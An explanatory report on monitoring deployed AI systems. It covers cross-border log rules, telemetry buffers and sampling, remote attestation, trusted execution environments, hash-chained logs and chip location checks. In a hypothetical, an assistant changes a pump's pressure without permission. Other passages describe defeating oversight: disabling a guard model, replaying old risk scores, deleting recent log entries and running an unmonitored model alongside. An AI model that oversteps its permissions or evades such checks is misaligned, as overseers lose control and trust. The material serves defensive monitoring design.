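Tesla trains its driver-assistance software on video from its customers' cars. On 12 May 2021, Chinese regulators released draft rules on vehicle data, according to Tang (2021), *Tesla Sets Up Local Car Data Center in China*. Officials were already worried about the cars' cameras, and some government offices had told staff not to park Teslas inside their compounds, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. On 25 May, Tesla announced on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that it would keep all data from cars it sold in mainland China inside the country. Barrett (2021), in *Tesla changes its China data policy after government scrutiny*, noted that Tesla did not give the location, cost or size of its new data centre.

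Suspicion persisted despite local storage. *Chinese Tesla data to be stored on mainland* (Yang, 2023) reports that in August 2023 Tesla repeated its pledge to store Chinese data on the mainland, after an airport in Hunan province banned its cars from public parking areas.

The restrictions also kept the video from the engineers who wanted it. Fortune (2021) had pointed out that China's export reviews might separate Tesla's Chinese data from the systems it used elsewhere. On an earnings call in January 2025, Elon Musk said that China would not let Tesla send training video abroad and that the US government would not let the company train in China. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla was instead using videos of Chinese streets it found online.

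Tesla has since moved more of the work to China. Its AI training centre in Shanghai opened in February 2026, and all its Chinese data now stays in the country, according to a domestic press report cited in Global Times' *Reports of Tesla shutting down Shanghai data center ‘false’*. The Chinese state-owned newspaper did not explain what had happened to the American restriction. Tesla later began sending assisted-driving software to eligible cars in China. An industry observer quoted in Global Times' *Tesla to roll out driver-assistance features in China* thought data rules had probably helped shape the local version.

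Within two weeks of the draft rules, Tesla promised to store data locally, but it took nearly five years to open a centre where it could train on the data. A developer that agrees to keep its logs in a region should therefore plan early for the staff and computers it will need to use those logs.

Tesla's case is only partly comparable to monitoring, because Tesla wanted large amounts of raw video for training. To monitor safety, it might learn a good deal without exporting any video, by counting how often drivers took over from the software at each type of junction. Tesla's cameras also film passers-by and military gates, whereas the repair assistant mostly receives what its users choose to give it. Tesla has its own staff in Shanghai to work with the data, while a developer that sells through a partner may have no staff in the country.

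### The F-35's maintenance data

Several allied air forces fly the F-35, a fighter jet from an American-led program. Its operators used ALIS, a Lockheed Martin logistics system, to plan missions, order parts and guide repairs, and ALIS sent data back to the United States. Some partners feared the data would show the American military and Lockheed when and where their jets were flying. Defense News (2019) obtained Pentagon documents that trace the concern to an Australian review in 2013. Norway found that one of its jets was sending sensitive data to Lockheed's American servers, according to Israel Defense's *Norway*.

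The Pentagon did not list the problem as a serious deficiency until December 2016. According to one of the documents, at least two countries had threatened to leave the programme or stop sending data, though the programme's head, Vice Admiral Mat Winter, said nobody had ever told him that.

On 17 August 2018 the Pentagon ordered a remedy from Lockheed, a tool that let each country "review and block messages" before they left. It cost $26,127,742, according to the contract notice reprinted in *Local Navy Contract Awards*, and the partners paid for all of it, The War Zone reported. Partners had already been able to block some data with temporary software patches, including pilots' names and the location and availability of aircraft, according to FlightGlobal. By June 2019 Norway, Israel, Britain and Italy all had the tool.

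Blocking data could hurt the partners as well as Lockheed. Defense News explained that without the data, an air force might have to carry out extra inspections, and Lockheed would find it harder to supply spare parts on time. Engineers planned a later version that would separate the data a country could release from the rest of each message, which suggests that the first version often held back both. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, later reported that the successor to ALIS would keep separate unit, country and enterprise levels, so each country could still check data at the country level before it leaves.

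The partners' willingness to pay suggests that customers will keep sharing data if they control the filter. The partners waited about six years for their filter, and an AI developer could avoid a similar dispute by offering one from the start.

Filtering an AI system's logs would be harder. A maintenance record keeps the aircraft's location in a field that software can remove, but a user might mention a location anywhere in a message to an assistant. The air forces also wanted most of their data to get through, because it helped them get spare parts. A customer has much less to gain from sending evidence that its staff misused an assistant, so a filter under its control may remove the entries the developer most needs.

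### A flagged request at a hospital

Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses an American developer's assistant. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a laboratory scientist pastes in part of a patient's record and asks how to grow a larger culture of a dangerous bacterium from the patient's blood. The guard model flags the request as possible weapons work and blocks the account from asking more biology questions. The developer's main review team is in San Francisco, where it is 9 a.m.

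The request is innocent, but the facts that would prove it, the patient's infection and the scientist's job, are the ones the hospital is most reluctant to send. The table assumes that the contracts are already in place and that everyone in Europe works office hours. The times are invented to show where the delays come from.

| Solution | What leaves Europe | Who reads the request | Time to a decision |
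|---|---|---|---|
| Export raw logs | The request, the patient's record, the account, the time and the risk score | The developer's reviewer in San Francisco | 1 hour |
| Keep logs and reviewers in the region | The risk score, the model version and the reviewer's conclusion | The developer's reviewer in Dublin | 64 hours, on Monday morning |
| Process locally and export findings | The risk score, the category and the model version | The hospital's security officer, if the developer asks | 66 hours, at noon on Monday |
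| Use a trusted third party | The risk score and the auditor's answers | An auditor in Paris | 112 hours, on Wednesday morning |

The guard model blocks the account within seconds under all four solutions, so a real attacker would gain little from the weekend delay. That delay mainly hurts the scientist, who has a sick patient and can't use the assistant until somebody lifts the block.

Exporting raw logs is fastest, but the hospital could send much less than the table shows. The reviewer needs the diagnosis, the job title and the question, but not the patient's name or date of birth. The hospital would also want the developer to act only on the hospital's instructions, because the developer would have trouble finding a lawful basis for reading health data for its own purposes.

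The developer could speed up the regional review by staffing it at all hours. Covering one desk for all 168 hours of the week would take five people working 35 hours each, not counting holidays. For a handful of flags a month, it would be cheaper to agree on an exception in advance. A doctor on duty at the hospital could check the flagged request, remove the identifying details and release that one request to San Francisco. The GDPR would still require a ground for this transfer, but with the Data Privacy Framework or standard clauses in place, the doctor wouldn't need to consult a lawyer before releasing the request.

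In Shanghai the same exception would take far more preparation. Health records are sensitive information, so the hospital would normally need a filed contract or a certificate to export even one patient's details. If the authorities had classed the hospital as critical infrastructure, it would need a security assessment, which can take 45 working days, or nine weeks.

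## Choosing what the system records and what it sends back

A developer can only investigate what its system recorded at the time. If the repair assistant never records which tools it called, the developer cannot recover that information later, even with the customer's agreement. The developer therefore has to choose what to record before it ships the terminals, and then decide which records to send over a weak or expensive connection.

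A terminal can keep a detailed record for weeks and send only a few numbers an hour, as long as the developer can request more of the record when the numbers look wrong.

### Signals from a heartbeat to a full request

The table lists eight signals, ordered roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that reveal the most. A heartbeat is a short message that a device sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running and can report.

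| Signal | Faults it can reveal | What it discloses about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | The terminal is off, broken or out of reach | When the terminal is on and, from its network address, roughly where |
| Software and model version | The terminal missed an update or runs a modified copy | Almost nothing, though an attacker could use it to find terminals with known flaws |
| Latency (response time) and errors | Overheating, full memory, a tool that no longer responds | How busy the technician is |
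| Input and output statistics | A new type of pump, a scratched camera lens, a jump in refusals | What kind of work the site is doing |
| Confidence | Requests unlike the training data | Little by itself, but low scores may hint at unusual equipment |
| Guard-model scores | Attempted misuse, or a guard model that blocks ordinary work | A suspicion about a person, which may be wrong |
| Tool calls | Harmful, failed or endlessly repeated actions | Which parts the technician ordered and which settings changed |
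| Full requests | Wrong advice, and the wording that got past a safeguard | Everything the technician typed or photographed |

Version numbers add little data to an upload, and the developer needs them to interpret most of the other signals. The chip maker Nordic Semiconductor's *Model lifecycle and observability* describes a library for small models that sort inputs into classes, such as one that detects spoken commands. The library runs on the device, tracks how often the model predicts each class, its confidence and how often its prediction switches, and uploads the figures periodically. A slow change over weeks suggests drift, which is a change after deployment in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. A sudden change right after an update is more likely to come from a bug in the code that prepares the inputs. Nordic's example is a motion sensor whose range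 changes from 2g to 16g without the application allowing for it. An engineer who didn't know when each device had updated could easily mistake this bug for drift.

These statistics miss some faults. If the model predicts correctly but the code after it applies a threshold to the wrong class, the product misbehaves while all the statistics look normal. Nordic lists this pattern too, but gives no data on how often its diagnoses are right.

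Summarising a language assistant's output is harder because its answers don't fall into a fixed list of classes. The terminal can count requests by language, length and topic, and record how often the assistant refuses. It can estimate confidence by averaging the probabilities the model gave to the words it chose, but these can be high even when the answer is wrong. The developer also needs statistical tests to tell whether a shift in any of these figures is more than chance.

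*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* points out that a record of tool calls can reveal unsafe actions, as well as loops and invalid calls that a satisfactory answer would hide. The record should include each tool's name, the values the assistant passed to it and what it returned. Some of those values, such as the delivery address on an order for parts, are as private as the request itself.

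### What teams record and what they lack

Many teams don't record even the signals that are easy to collect. In the focus groups that Leest and colleagues ran, only three of seven groups systematically captured operating measures such as latency. Only one captured descriptive information about the model, and only one tracked the settings that turned its predictions into decisions. Four groups were at an early stage, meaning they relied mainly on manual work and rarely acted on the basic tracking they had. Most of these groups worked in banking or e-commerce, so they probably had better network connections than people who monitor devices in remote places.

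Buying more tools may not help much if nobody connects their results. Leest and colleagues cite earlier research in which staff responded to an alert by manually matching error flags across systems and contacting other teams. They also cite a survey in which 77 percent of respondents had either no monitoring tools or only tools they had built themselves. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies and similarly found that the mechanisms in them could often detect or document a problem, but rarely connected the signal with the model's history and a person accountable for acting on it. For the repair assistant, a first step would be to include the model version and the name of the engineer on duty in every alert.

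Some information can't be collected because people acted on the system's advice. If a technician replaces a valve early on the assistant's advice, nobody will learn whether the old one would have failed. Focus groups described the same difficulty with early interventions for at-risk patients.

The evidence that monitoring tools work is thin. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* covers 78 sources that present an approach or tool, of which 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine report a test in live use. No source in the review describes monitoring a whole system, from data preparation to the effect on the business. Everything the review found on how well AI agents carry out tasks came from sources outside the formal academic literature, such as preprints and tool makers' websites. A developer that wants to log its assistant's tool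 calls will therefore have to rely largely on its own testing.

### From the terminal to the developer

Suppose a technician asks the repair assistant how tightly to fasten a bolt. The terminal writes an entry of about 20 kB containing the time, the software versions, the question, the answer, any tool calls and the guard model's score.

The entry goes into a buffer, a fixed amount of storage that overwrites its oldest entries when it is full. A buffer of 256 MB holds 12,800 entries, or about 64 days of work at 200 requests a day. If a customer complains 70 days after a request, the entry for that request has already been overwritten. If one request in ten included a 2 MB photograph and the terminal kept it, the buffer would hold less than six days of work.

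A fault can also destroy the evidence of its cause. If the assistant got stuck in a loop and wrote an entry every second, it would overwrite the entire buffer, including the entry that showed how the loop began, in about three and a half hours. The developer can prevent this by limiting how many near-identical entries the terminal keeps.

Every hour the terminal condenses its new entries into a 2 kB summary. Averages make poor summaries because they hide rare failures. If 198 requests take one second each and two take 101 seconds, the average is two seconds, which looks reasonable. A better summary counts the requests in each range, such as under five seconds or over a minute. The developer can't add new counts to old summaries once the terminal has overwritten the original entries, so it should choose the categories carefully before release.

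Summaries show that something happened but rarely why, so the terminal also needs triggers, which are rules that save the detail around an event, as a dashboard camera saves the footage before and after a collision. When the guard model gives a high score, a tool call fails or the technician marks an answer as wrong, the terminal copies that entry, the ten before it and the ten after it into protected storage. These 21 entries total 420 kB, and the earlier ones may show what led to the problem.

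The terminal also saves a random sample of requests, whether or not anything seems wrong. It should choose them using a random number, because a simple rule such as "the first request of each hour" could over-represent whatever technicians do at the start of a shift. If the developer needs to understand exchanges with several questions, the terminal should sample whole conversations.

The system queues all this material until it has a connection. It sends heartbeats and version numbers first because they are tiny, then serious alerts, summaries and the random sample. If it always follows this order strictly, a faulty trigger that fires hundreds of times could fill every short connection with its entries, and the sample would never be sent. Reserving a tenth of each connection for the sample prevents this.

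After an outage, the terminal sends its backlog and deletes each item from the queue only when the developer's server confirms receipt. If the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the terminal, the terminal can send the same item twice, so every item needs a unique number that lets the server identify and discard the duplicate. The numbers also preserve the order of events if the terminal's clock drifts. When thousands of terminals regain service together, each should wait a random time before sending, or they may overload the server.

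Late reports can also make the developer's recent figures misleading. If terminals with poor reception also give the worst answers, Monday's error rate may look low on Tuesday but high by the following week, when their reports arrive. The server should therefore store both the time of each event and the time its report arrived, and the developer should treat recent totals as provisional.

### Why triggers need a random sample

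A trigger catches only the faults that somebody anticipated. Suppose an update makes the assistant give the tightening torque for an older kind of bolt. The answer is quick and confident, no tool fails, the guard model doesn't flag it as dangerous, and the technician trusts the number and moves on. No trigger fires, even if bolts later work loose.

If the fault affects one request in 500, the fleet gives 20,000 wrong answers a day. A random sample of one request in 1,000 contains 10,000 requests a day, of which about 20 show the fault. A reviewer who reads 480 of the sampled requests a day will see about one faulty answer a day on average, and has a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one within three days. The reviewer still has to recognise the mistake, so the developer needs someone who knows the correct torque, or software that can look it up.

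The developer can also use the sample to estimate how often ordinary answers are wrong. Entries saved by triggers are unsuitable for this estimate because, like the hard questions that a terminal passes to the cloud, they are unrepresentative.

Random sampling is a poor way to catch rare misuse. The sample would have only a 4 percent chance of including any of the contractor's forty questions. Triggers and sampling therefore complement each other, and dropping either to save resources would be a mistake.

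### What the example fleet would have to send

The next table gives the daily volume for several designs, assuming that triggers fire on one request in 1,000 and that the terminals send text but no photographs.

| What the terminals send | Per terminal per day | Whole fleet per day | What the developer can no longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 100-byte heartbeat every hour | 2.4 kB | 120 MB | Whether the assistant's answers are any good |
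| Hourly summaries | 48 kB | 2.4 GB | What anyone asked, or how often something happened that the summary didn't count |
| Summaries and a random sample | 52 kB | 2.6 GB | What led up to a particular incident, unless the sample happened to include it |
| Summaries, sample and triggered entries | 136 kB | 6.8 GB | What one person asked over several weeks, if few of the requests set off a trigger |
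| Full logs | 4 MB | 200 GB | Whether the advice worked once the technician opened the pump |

Combining summaries, a sample and triggers produces about 3 percent as much data as full logs. The difference matters most on a bad connection. After a week offline, a typical terminal using this design would have just under 1 MB to send, which takes about 20 seconds at 50 kB a second. Full logs for the same week would take more than nine minutes, and the technician might drive out of range before the upload finished.

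A large data centre could easily handle 200 GB a day, so a developer whose terminals are always online could collect everything. However, the developer would still have to justify exporting every technician's questions, most of which nobody would ever read.

For most fleets, it is probably best to send the smaller package and leave the full logs in the buffer. If the developer becomes suspicious of the contractor after two weeks, it can request the relevant entries from the six terminals he used, provided the customer's agreement allows this. The request has to reach each terminal before the 64 days run out. The developer also needs a reason to make the request, and forty innocent-looking questions may not give it one. Some laws require companies to keep certain logs for a fixed period, so the developer should check that the buffer is large enough.

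### Underwater vehicles and Project AMMO

The US Navy has had to update AI models in uncrewed underwater vehicles, which have far worse connections than the repair terminals. The vehicles use automatic target recognition, in which a model picks out objects such as mines in sonar and camera images. A model that works in one sea may do badly in another. Latent AI, one of the Navy's suppliers, quotes Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, as saying that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii.

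Software updates for uncrewed vehicles used to be slow. According to DIU's director, Doug Beck, operators of a vehicle called Lionfish took the software out and mailed it to engineers, who returned it six months later (Taylor, *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*, 2024). Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) adds that the Navy had tied software updates to hardware maintenance, so a better model couldn't be installed until the vehicle surfaced.

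The Navy and DIU began Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) in 2022. They hired five companies, which ExecutiveBiz names as Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. Each supplied part of a pipeline for tracking, changing and redeploying models, and Domino joined the parts on a secure government cloud. Contractor teams could work there without seeing each other's data and convert a finished model into a format that suited the vehicle.

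The Navy tried the whole sequence at an exercise in autumn 2023. According to Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned the updated models to the operators. Domino claims that retraining time fell from 12 months to six days and deployment time from six months to six days. The 97 percent reduction in Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* matches the drop from six months to six days, so it is probably the same result expressed as a percentage. Beck gave the new time for Lionfish as one to two weeks, and as six days in an exercise with the Australians.

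The Navy probably does update models much faster now, since officials as well as vendors have said so, and mailing software back and forth is easy to improve on. But these figures measure only speed, and Domino's accounts don't include how many mines the vehicles found before and after an update, how many false alarms they raised, or which signals they recorded. A six-day update is useful only if the new model is better, and the Navy needs good records from the vehicle to tell whether it is.

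The six days also don't appear to include the time before the data reaches the engineers. If a vehicle stayed out for three weeks and its model began missing a new type of mine on the first day, the fault would last 27 days even with a six-day update. Buffering would determine whether the engineers had the right images when the vehicle returned, but improving it would not shorten the wait.

Moving the data is itself a serious problem. In an interview in *DIU Is Vehicle for Boosting Navy Technology* (Fitzpatrick, 2025), Campbell said that a destroyer's weapons systems generate terabytes of data a day and that the Navy could do much better at saving it and moving it to cloud storage. With full logs, the whole repair fleet would produce a fifth of a terabyte a day.

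The Navy has kept funding AMMO, awarding Domino $16.5 million in 2025, when the project was already expanding beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). In April 2026, during the effort to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, it awarded the company a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) reports that the software lets the Navy monitor models in the field, identify failures and push corrections. Domino's chief operating officer said the technology could prepare vehicles trained on Russian mines for Iranian ones in a week rather than a year. The Navy had no immediate comment.

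Defense Innovation Unit's *Department of Defense Successfully Deploys Commercial AI Solutions* (2024) describes a separate DIU project, a database that lets uncrewed vehicles share data with one another when they have little or no outside connection. The project aimed to give the vehicles a common picture of their surroundings, but repair terminals could relay monitoring reports in the same way, which could shorten the wait for data. A terminal in a valley could pass its encrypted summary to a colleague's terminal, and whichever reached town first would send both summaries.

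### Getting logs out of an air-gapped site

An air-gapped site may still have a working internal network, so its terminals can send their entries to a log server inside the building. A refinery with 500 terminals would produce 2 GB of full logs a day, and a 1 TB disk would hold 500 days of them. Storage is therefore rarely the difficulty, but someone has to decide what may leave the site, and that person's time is limited.

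Suppose the refinery agrees to a release each month. In that time its staff make three million requests, but the security officer can spare only one day for the review and can read about 480 entries. Software on the log server could prepare a package with three parts:

- Summaries that contain only numbers and codes from an agreed list. Software can reject anything else, so the officer only has to check whether the totals themselves are sensitive.
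- Up to 180 entries that set off a trigger, with the most serious first.
- A random sample of 300 other entries.

The officer reads the text, removes names and secrets, and passes the package to a second person for approval. They can then copy it to a new disk or send it through a data diode, a device that physically limits data to travelling in one direction. The site keeps a copy of the package and the original entries so it can answer questions about them.

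Withholding entries can bias the random sample. If the officer holds back 60 of the 300 because they mention a secret process, the remaining 240 no longer represent the site, since the assistant may do worst on the secret equipment. The officer should at least report how many entries they withheld and why. An even better option is for an engineer at the refinery to mark each withheld answer right or wrong, so that the developer has an error rate for the whole sample without seeing the sensitive text.

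Monthly releases are also slow. On average, an event occurs about 15 days before the end of the month, so if preparation and approval take another week, the developer learns of it after about 22 days. That may be acceptable for a gradual decline in accuracy, but it is far too long if an assistant has started changing pressure settings. For such cases, the refinery needs its own alerts and someone on every shift with the authority to act on them. The developer can help by writing instructions in advance and agreeing on a short, harmless message that the refinery may phone in without a full review.

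The developer can send questions to the refinery with its updates. If it learns elsewhere that the assistant has been confusing two kinds of seal, it can include a search in the next delivery. The refinery runs the search over its 500 days of logs and adds the count to its next release, so the developer may wait two months for an answer it could have got from a connected terminal in minutes.

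## Checking that reports from remote systems are genuine

A developer that receives a disk of logs from the refinery can't tell from the contents whether someone there edited them first. Hourly reports from a connected terminal have the same weakness, because whoever controls the hardware can usually control what it reports. Suppose a customer switches off the guard model because it keeps blocking ordinary repairs. If the customer's engineers then resend last month's risk scores with new dates, the terminals will appear to be working normally.

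To trust a report, the developer needs to know that the device it names sent it, that the device is running the approved model and software, and that the record is complete. Confirming one of these doesn't confirm the others. A genuine device can run a modified model, and someone can delete an afternoon's entries from a log even if the device is unmodified.

### Did this device send the report?

A digital signature can show which device sent a report. Each device keeps a private key secret, and the developer holds the matching public key. Before sending a report, the device computes a hash of its contents, a short string that changes completely if even one character of the report changes, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The developer computes the hash of the report it receives and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. Someone who changed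 "12 refusals" to "0 refusals" in transit couldn't make a matching signature without the private key.

If the terminal keeps the key in an ordinary file, an administrator can copy the key to a laptop and sign anything. Manufacturers therefore put the key in a security chip, or a protected part of the processor, that produces signatures but doesn't release the key. Someone could also resend an old report, whose signature would still be valid. To catch this, the developer sends a nonce, a random number that it never reuses, which the terminal must include in its next report.

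Developers shouldn't copy the security design of a messaging app unchanged. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) notes that encrypted messaging systems often provide deniability, which means that nobody can prove a particular user wrote a message. After an accident, a developer may need to prove to a regulator which terminal wrote a report.

### Is it running the approved software?

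A terminal with modified software can still produce valid signatures. To detect the modification, the developer needs remote attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about which software it is running. On the repair terminals, the process would work like this:

1. When the terminal turns on, the processor runs a small program that the manufacturer built in and nobody can change. This program hashes the next program, stores the hash in a protected register, and only then starts that program.
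2. Each program does the same for the one after it, until the register covers the operating system, the assistant's software, the guard model and the model's weights.
3. The developer sends a nonce.
4. The security chip signs the register's value together with the nonce, using a key from the factory. It also sends a certificate in which the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
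5. A verifier, which may be the developer's own server, checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce. It then compares the register's value with reference values for the approved versions.

The first two steps are called measured start-up. No program can overwrite the register directly. It can only add a measurement, and the chip then calculates

new value = hash(old value, new measurement),

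so the final value depends on every program and on the order in which they started. A tampered operating system could give a false hash for the guard model, but the program before it has already recorded the tampered system's own hash. However, the register describes only what the terminal loaded at start-up. If someone breaks in an hour later and changes the software in memory, the value stays the same until the next restart.

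Nvidia uses a similar chain in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the computing for AI in data centres. According to Nvidia, a program on the customer's server collects measurements from each GPU, signed using certificates on the device. Nvidia's verification service compares these measurements with reference values that the company produces when it builds the GPU's basic firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand.

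Passing attestation means that the GPU is genuine and has firmware that Nvidia recognises. It doesn't identify the AI model running on the GPU, so a developer would have to measure its model separately. The result also doesn't have to trigger any action. In Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, the user or the control software has to mark a GPU as ready after attestation, according to Nvidia's documentation.

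Attestation can also raise false alarms. If the repair company has approved four versions of the assistant and three of the operating system, it must recognise twelve register values, one for each combination. If the terminals' manufacturer then sends 2,000 of them a security patch without telling the developer, all 2,000 will fail attestation, so a failure alone does not show that a terminal's owner has tampered with it.

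### What a protected environment hides from its operator

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor designed so that the machine's operator can't read or alter its contents, even with full control of the operating system. A developer could run the guard model and the log-writing software inside one, so that an administrator couldn't edit a risk score before the terminal signed it. Developers can also use TEEs to analyse user data without reading it themselves.

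In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) ran complete language-model agents in trusted execution environments on an edge device. An agent combines a language model with software that plans tasks and calls tools. They wanted to protect the companies that supply the model, the agent and the outside applications from one another and from the device's operating system. Each component runs in its own protected virtual machine, which starts from a publicly available software image and sends the component's owner a signed attestation. The owner checks the attestation before sending anything valuable, such as the model's weights. Trusted firmware of about 27,000 lines of code controls access to the protected memory, so the owners don't have to trust the roughly 300,000 lines of the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines.

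AgenTEE relies on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which no commercial chip yet supports, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a prototype on an inexpensive board. They tested a chatbot and a travel planner with two small models and took the median time over nine queries. The table compares it with ordinary programs on the same board.

| Agent and model | Ordinary programs | AgenTEE | Extra time |
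|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT2-Medium | 93.45 s | 98.25 s | 5.14% |
| Chatbot, Llama-3.2-1B | 277.80 s | 289.55 s | 4.23% |
| Travel planner, GPT2-Medium | 163.82 s | 170.77 s | 4.24% |
| Travel planner, Llama-3.2-1B | 462.31 s | 485.18 s | 4.95% |

The paper gives the last overhead as 4.08 percent, but the times it reports work out to 4.95 percent. Both figures are consistent with its claim that the total overhead is below 5.15 percent. Inference alone slowed by as much as 6.57 percent.

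Waiting almost five minutes for a chatbot's answer would bother a technician much more than the 5 percent overhead, which is hardly noticeable. Abdollahi and colleagues expect modern phones to be much faster, and a planned extension would let protected virtual machines use accelerators such as GPUs. The percentage overhead might then change, because accelerators speed up inference but not necessarily the work of protecting it. The results are a good reason to try TEEs for monitoring on edge devices, although the paper did not test monitoring and the hardware is not yet on sale.

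The operator also keeps some control over a system running in a trusted execution environment (TEE). In AgenTEE, the ordinary operating system still passes the user's requests to the agent, and the hypervisor still allocates processor time and memory. An operator could therefore change a question before it reached the TEE, or stop the agent from running. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that users trust their own devices. That assumption is reasonable when the goal is to protect a company's model, but not when a developer is checking up on a customer.

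They also exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. Researchers have repeatedly used both kinds of attack to extract secrets from commercial TEEs. Manufacturers can fix some of these weaknesses with new firmware, but others require new hardware. A TEE therefore protects fairly well against an administrator who wants to alter the logs, but much less well against a government laboratory that can take a terminal apart.

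### Is the record complete?

A developer can make a log tamper-evident by including a hash of the previous entry in each new one. Suppose the repair assistant changes a pump's pressure without permission, and the terminal writes three entries. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Contents | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
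| 1 | 09:00, assistant reads pressure, 4 bar | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:05, assistant sets pressure to 9 bar | 7c1e | a93b |
| 3 | 09:10, technician ends session | a93b | 52d0 |

Each hash covers both the contents of its entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes "9 bar" to "4 bar" in entry 2, that entry's hash changes from a93b to, say, e417. Entry 3 still contains a93b, which no longer matches entry 2's hash.

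A careful forger would then put e417 into entry 3 as well, so that entry's hash would no longer be 52d0. The log would now be consistent, and the developer could detect the change only if it already had 52d0. The terminal should therefore send its latest hash with every heartbeat. The developer needs only the hash for this check, so the entries can stay on the terminal.

Deleting the latest entries is much easier. If the forger removes entries 2 and 3 before the next heartbeat, the developer sees only one harmless pressure reading and no sign that other entries followed it.

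A counter in the security chip that can only go up would expose the deletion. The software increases the counter each time it writes an entry, and the chip signs the current count for each heartbeat. At ten o'clock the heartbeat would show a count of three, while the log contained only one entry. The counter also exposes losses that occur while a terminal is out of contact. If a terminal reconnects after a week in a valley and its counter has risen by 1,400 but its log has only 1,350 new entries, then 50 entries have been lost through either tampering or a fault.

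Heartbeats without a counter give less protection. An hourly heartbeat that carries the latest hash protects all entries written before it, but somebody can still delete entries written since.

These checks would fail if a modified assistant skipped the entry and didn't advance the counter, because the log would show no gap. The developer can therefore trust the log only as far as it trusts the attestation of the software that wrote it. In this example, the pump controller's own log would still show the change in pressure.

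The refinery can use the same technique without releasing more text. At the end of each month, the security officer gives the developer the log's latest hash, perhaps by telephone. The developer randomly chooses the 300 entries for the sample only after receiving the hash. The staff can no longer pick the tidiest answers, and they can't rewrite a chosen entry without breaking the hash chain.

If the officer still has to withhold 60 of the entries, the refinery can send a hash in place of each withheld text, provided the software built the chain from hashes of the texts. The developer can then confirm that the entries exist and that nobody has replaced them. The software needs to add random characters to each text before hashing it, because otherwise the developer could hash a guess such as "pump 3 has failed" and see whether it matched.

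### What a valid report leaves unproved

The approved model may behave badly even if every signature is valid, the software has the right measurements and no entry is missing. Attestation confirms only that a terminal is running the file the developer approved. If the approved model gives dangerous advice about one type of valve, every terminal running it will still pass the check. A model that a saboteur had poisoned before approval would also pass.

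The inputs may also be false. A camera can sign a photograph of a pump, but the signature doesn't show whether the camera was pointed at the pump or at an old picture of it. A faulty pressure sensor causes the same problem without any intent to deceive, because the terminal will sign its wrong readings.

Attestation also can't rule out a second, unmonitored copy running elsewhere. A developer can make copying harder by sending the weights only to a TEE that has passed attestation, as AgenTEE does. But instead of copying the model, a customer with something to hide can use the monitored assistant for routine repairs and a downloaded open-weight model for everything else, which is far easier than breaking into a TEE.

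### Verifying where a chip is

American lawmakers want to verify the location of AI chips to stop smugglers from taking them to China. The method that has attracted the most attention measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which returns its authenticated identity.

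Light travels about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre, so a signal can travel to a point about 100 km away and back in that time. A chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 2 ms must be within about 200 km of it. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would need at least 25 ms. The operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without obtaining its private key and replying from somewhere nearer the server.

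Real networks add delays that make location estimates less accurate. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An extra delay of a third of a millisecond can cause an error that large. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

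The industry has been inconsistent about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said that Nvidia representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

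Nvidia's later actions make Foster's account easier to believe. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The software estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

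Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News points out that nobody outside the company has checked the figure, and that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to operators that refuse. The service can monitor older Hopper chips but supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so a Hopper chip's identity will be harder to prove.

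The Chip Security Act was close to passing by early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, though Congress had yet to vote on the final package. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a mechanism that can prevent their diversion to countries such as China. The mechanism could be location tracking or merely inventory monitoring.

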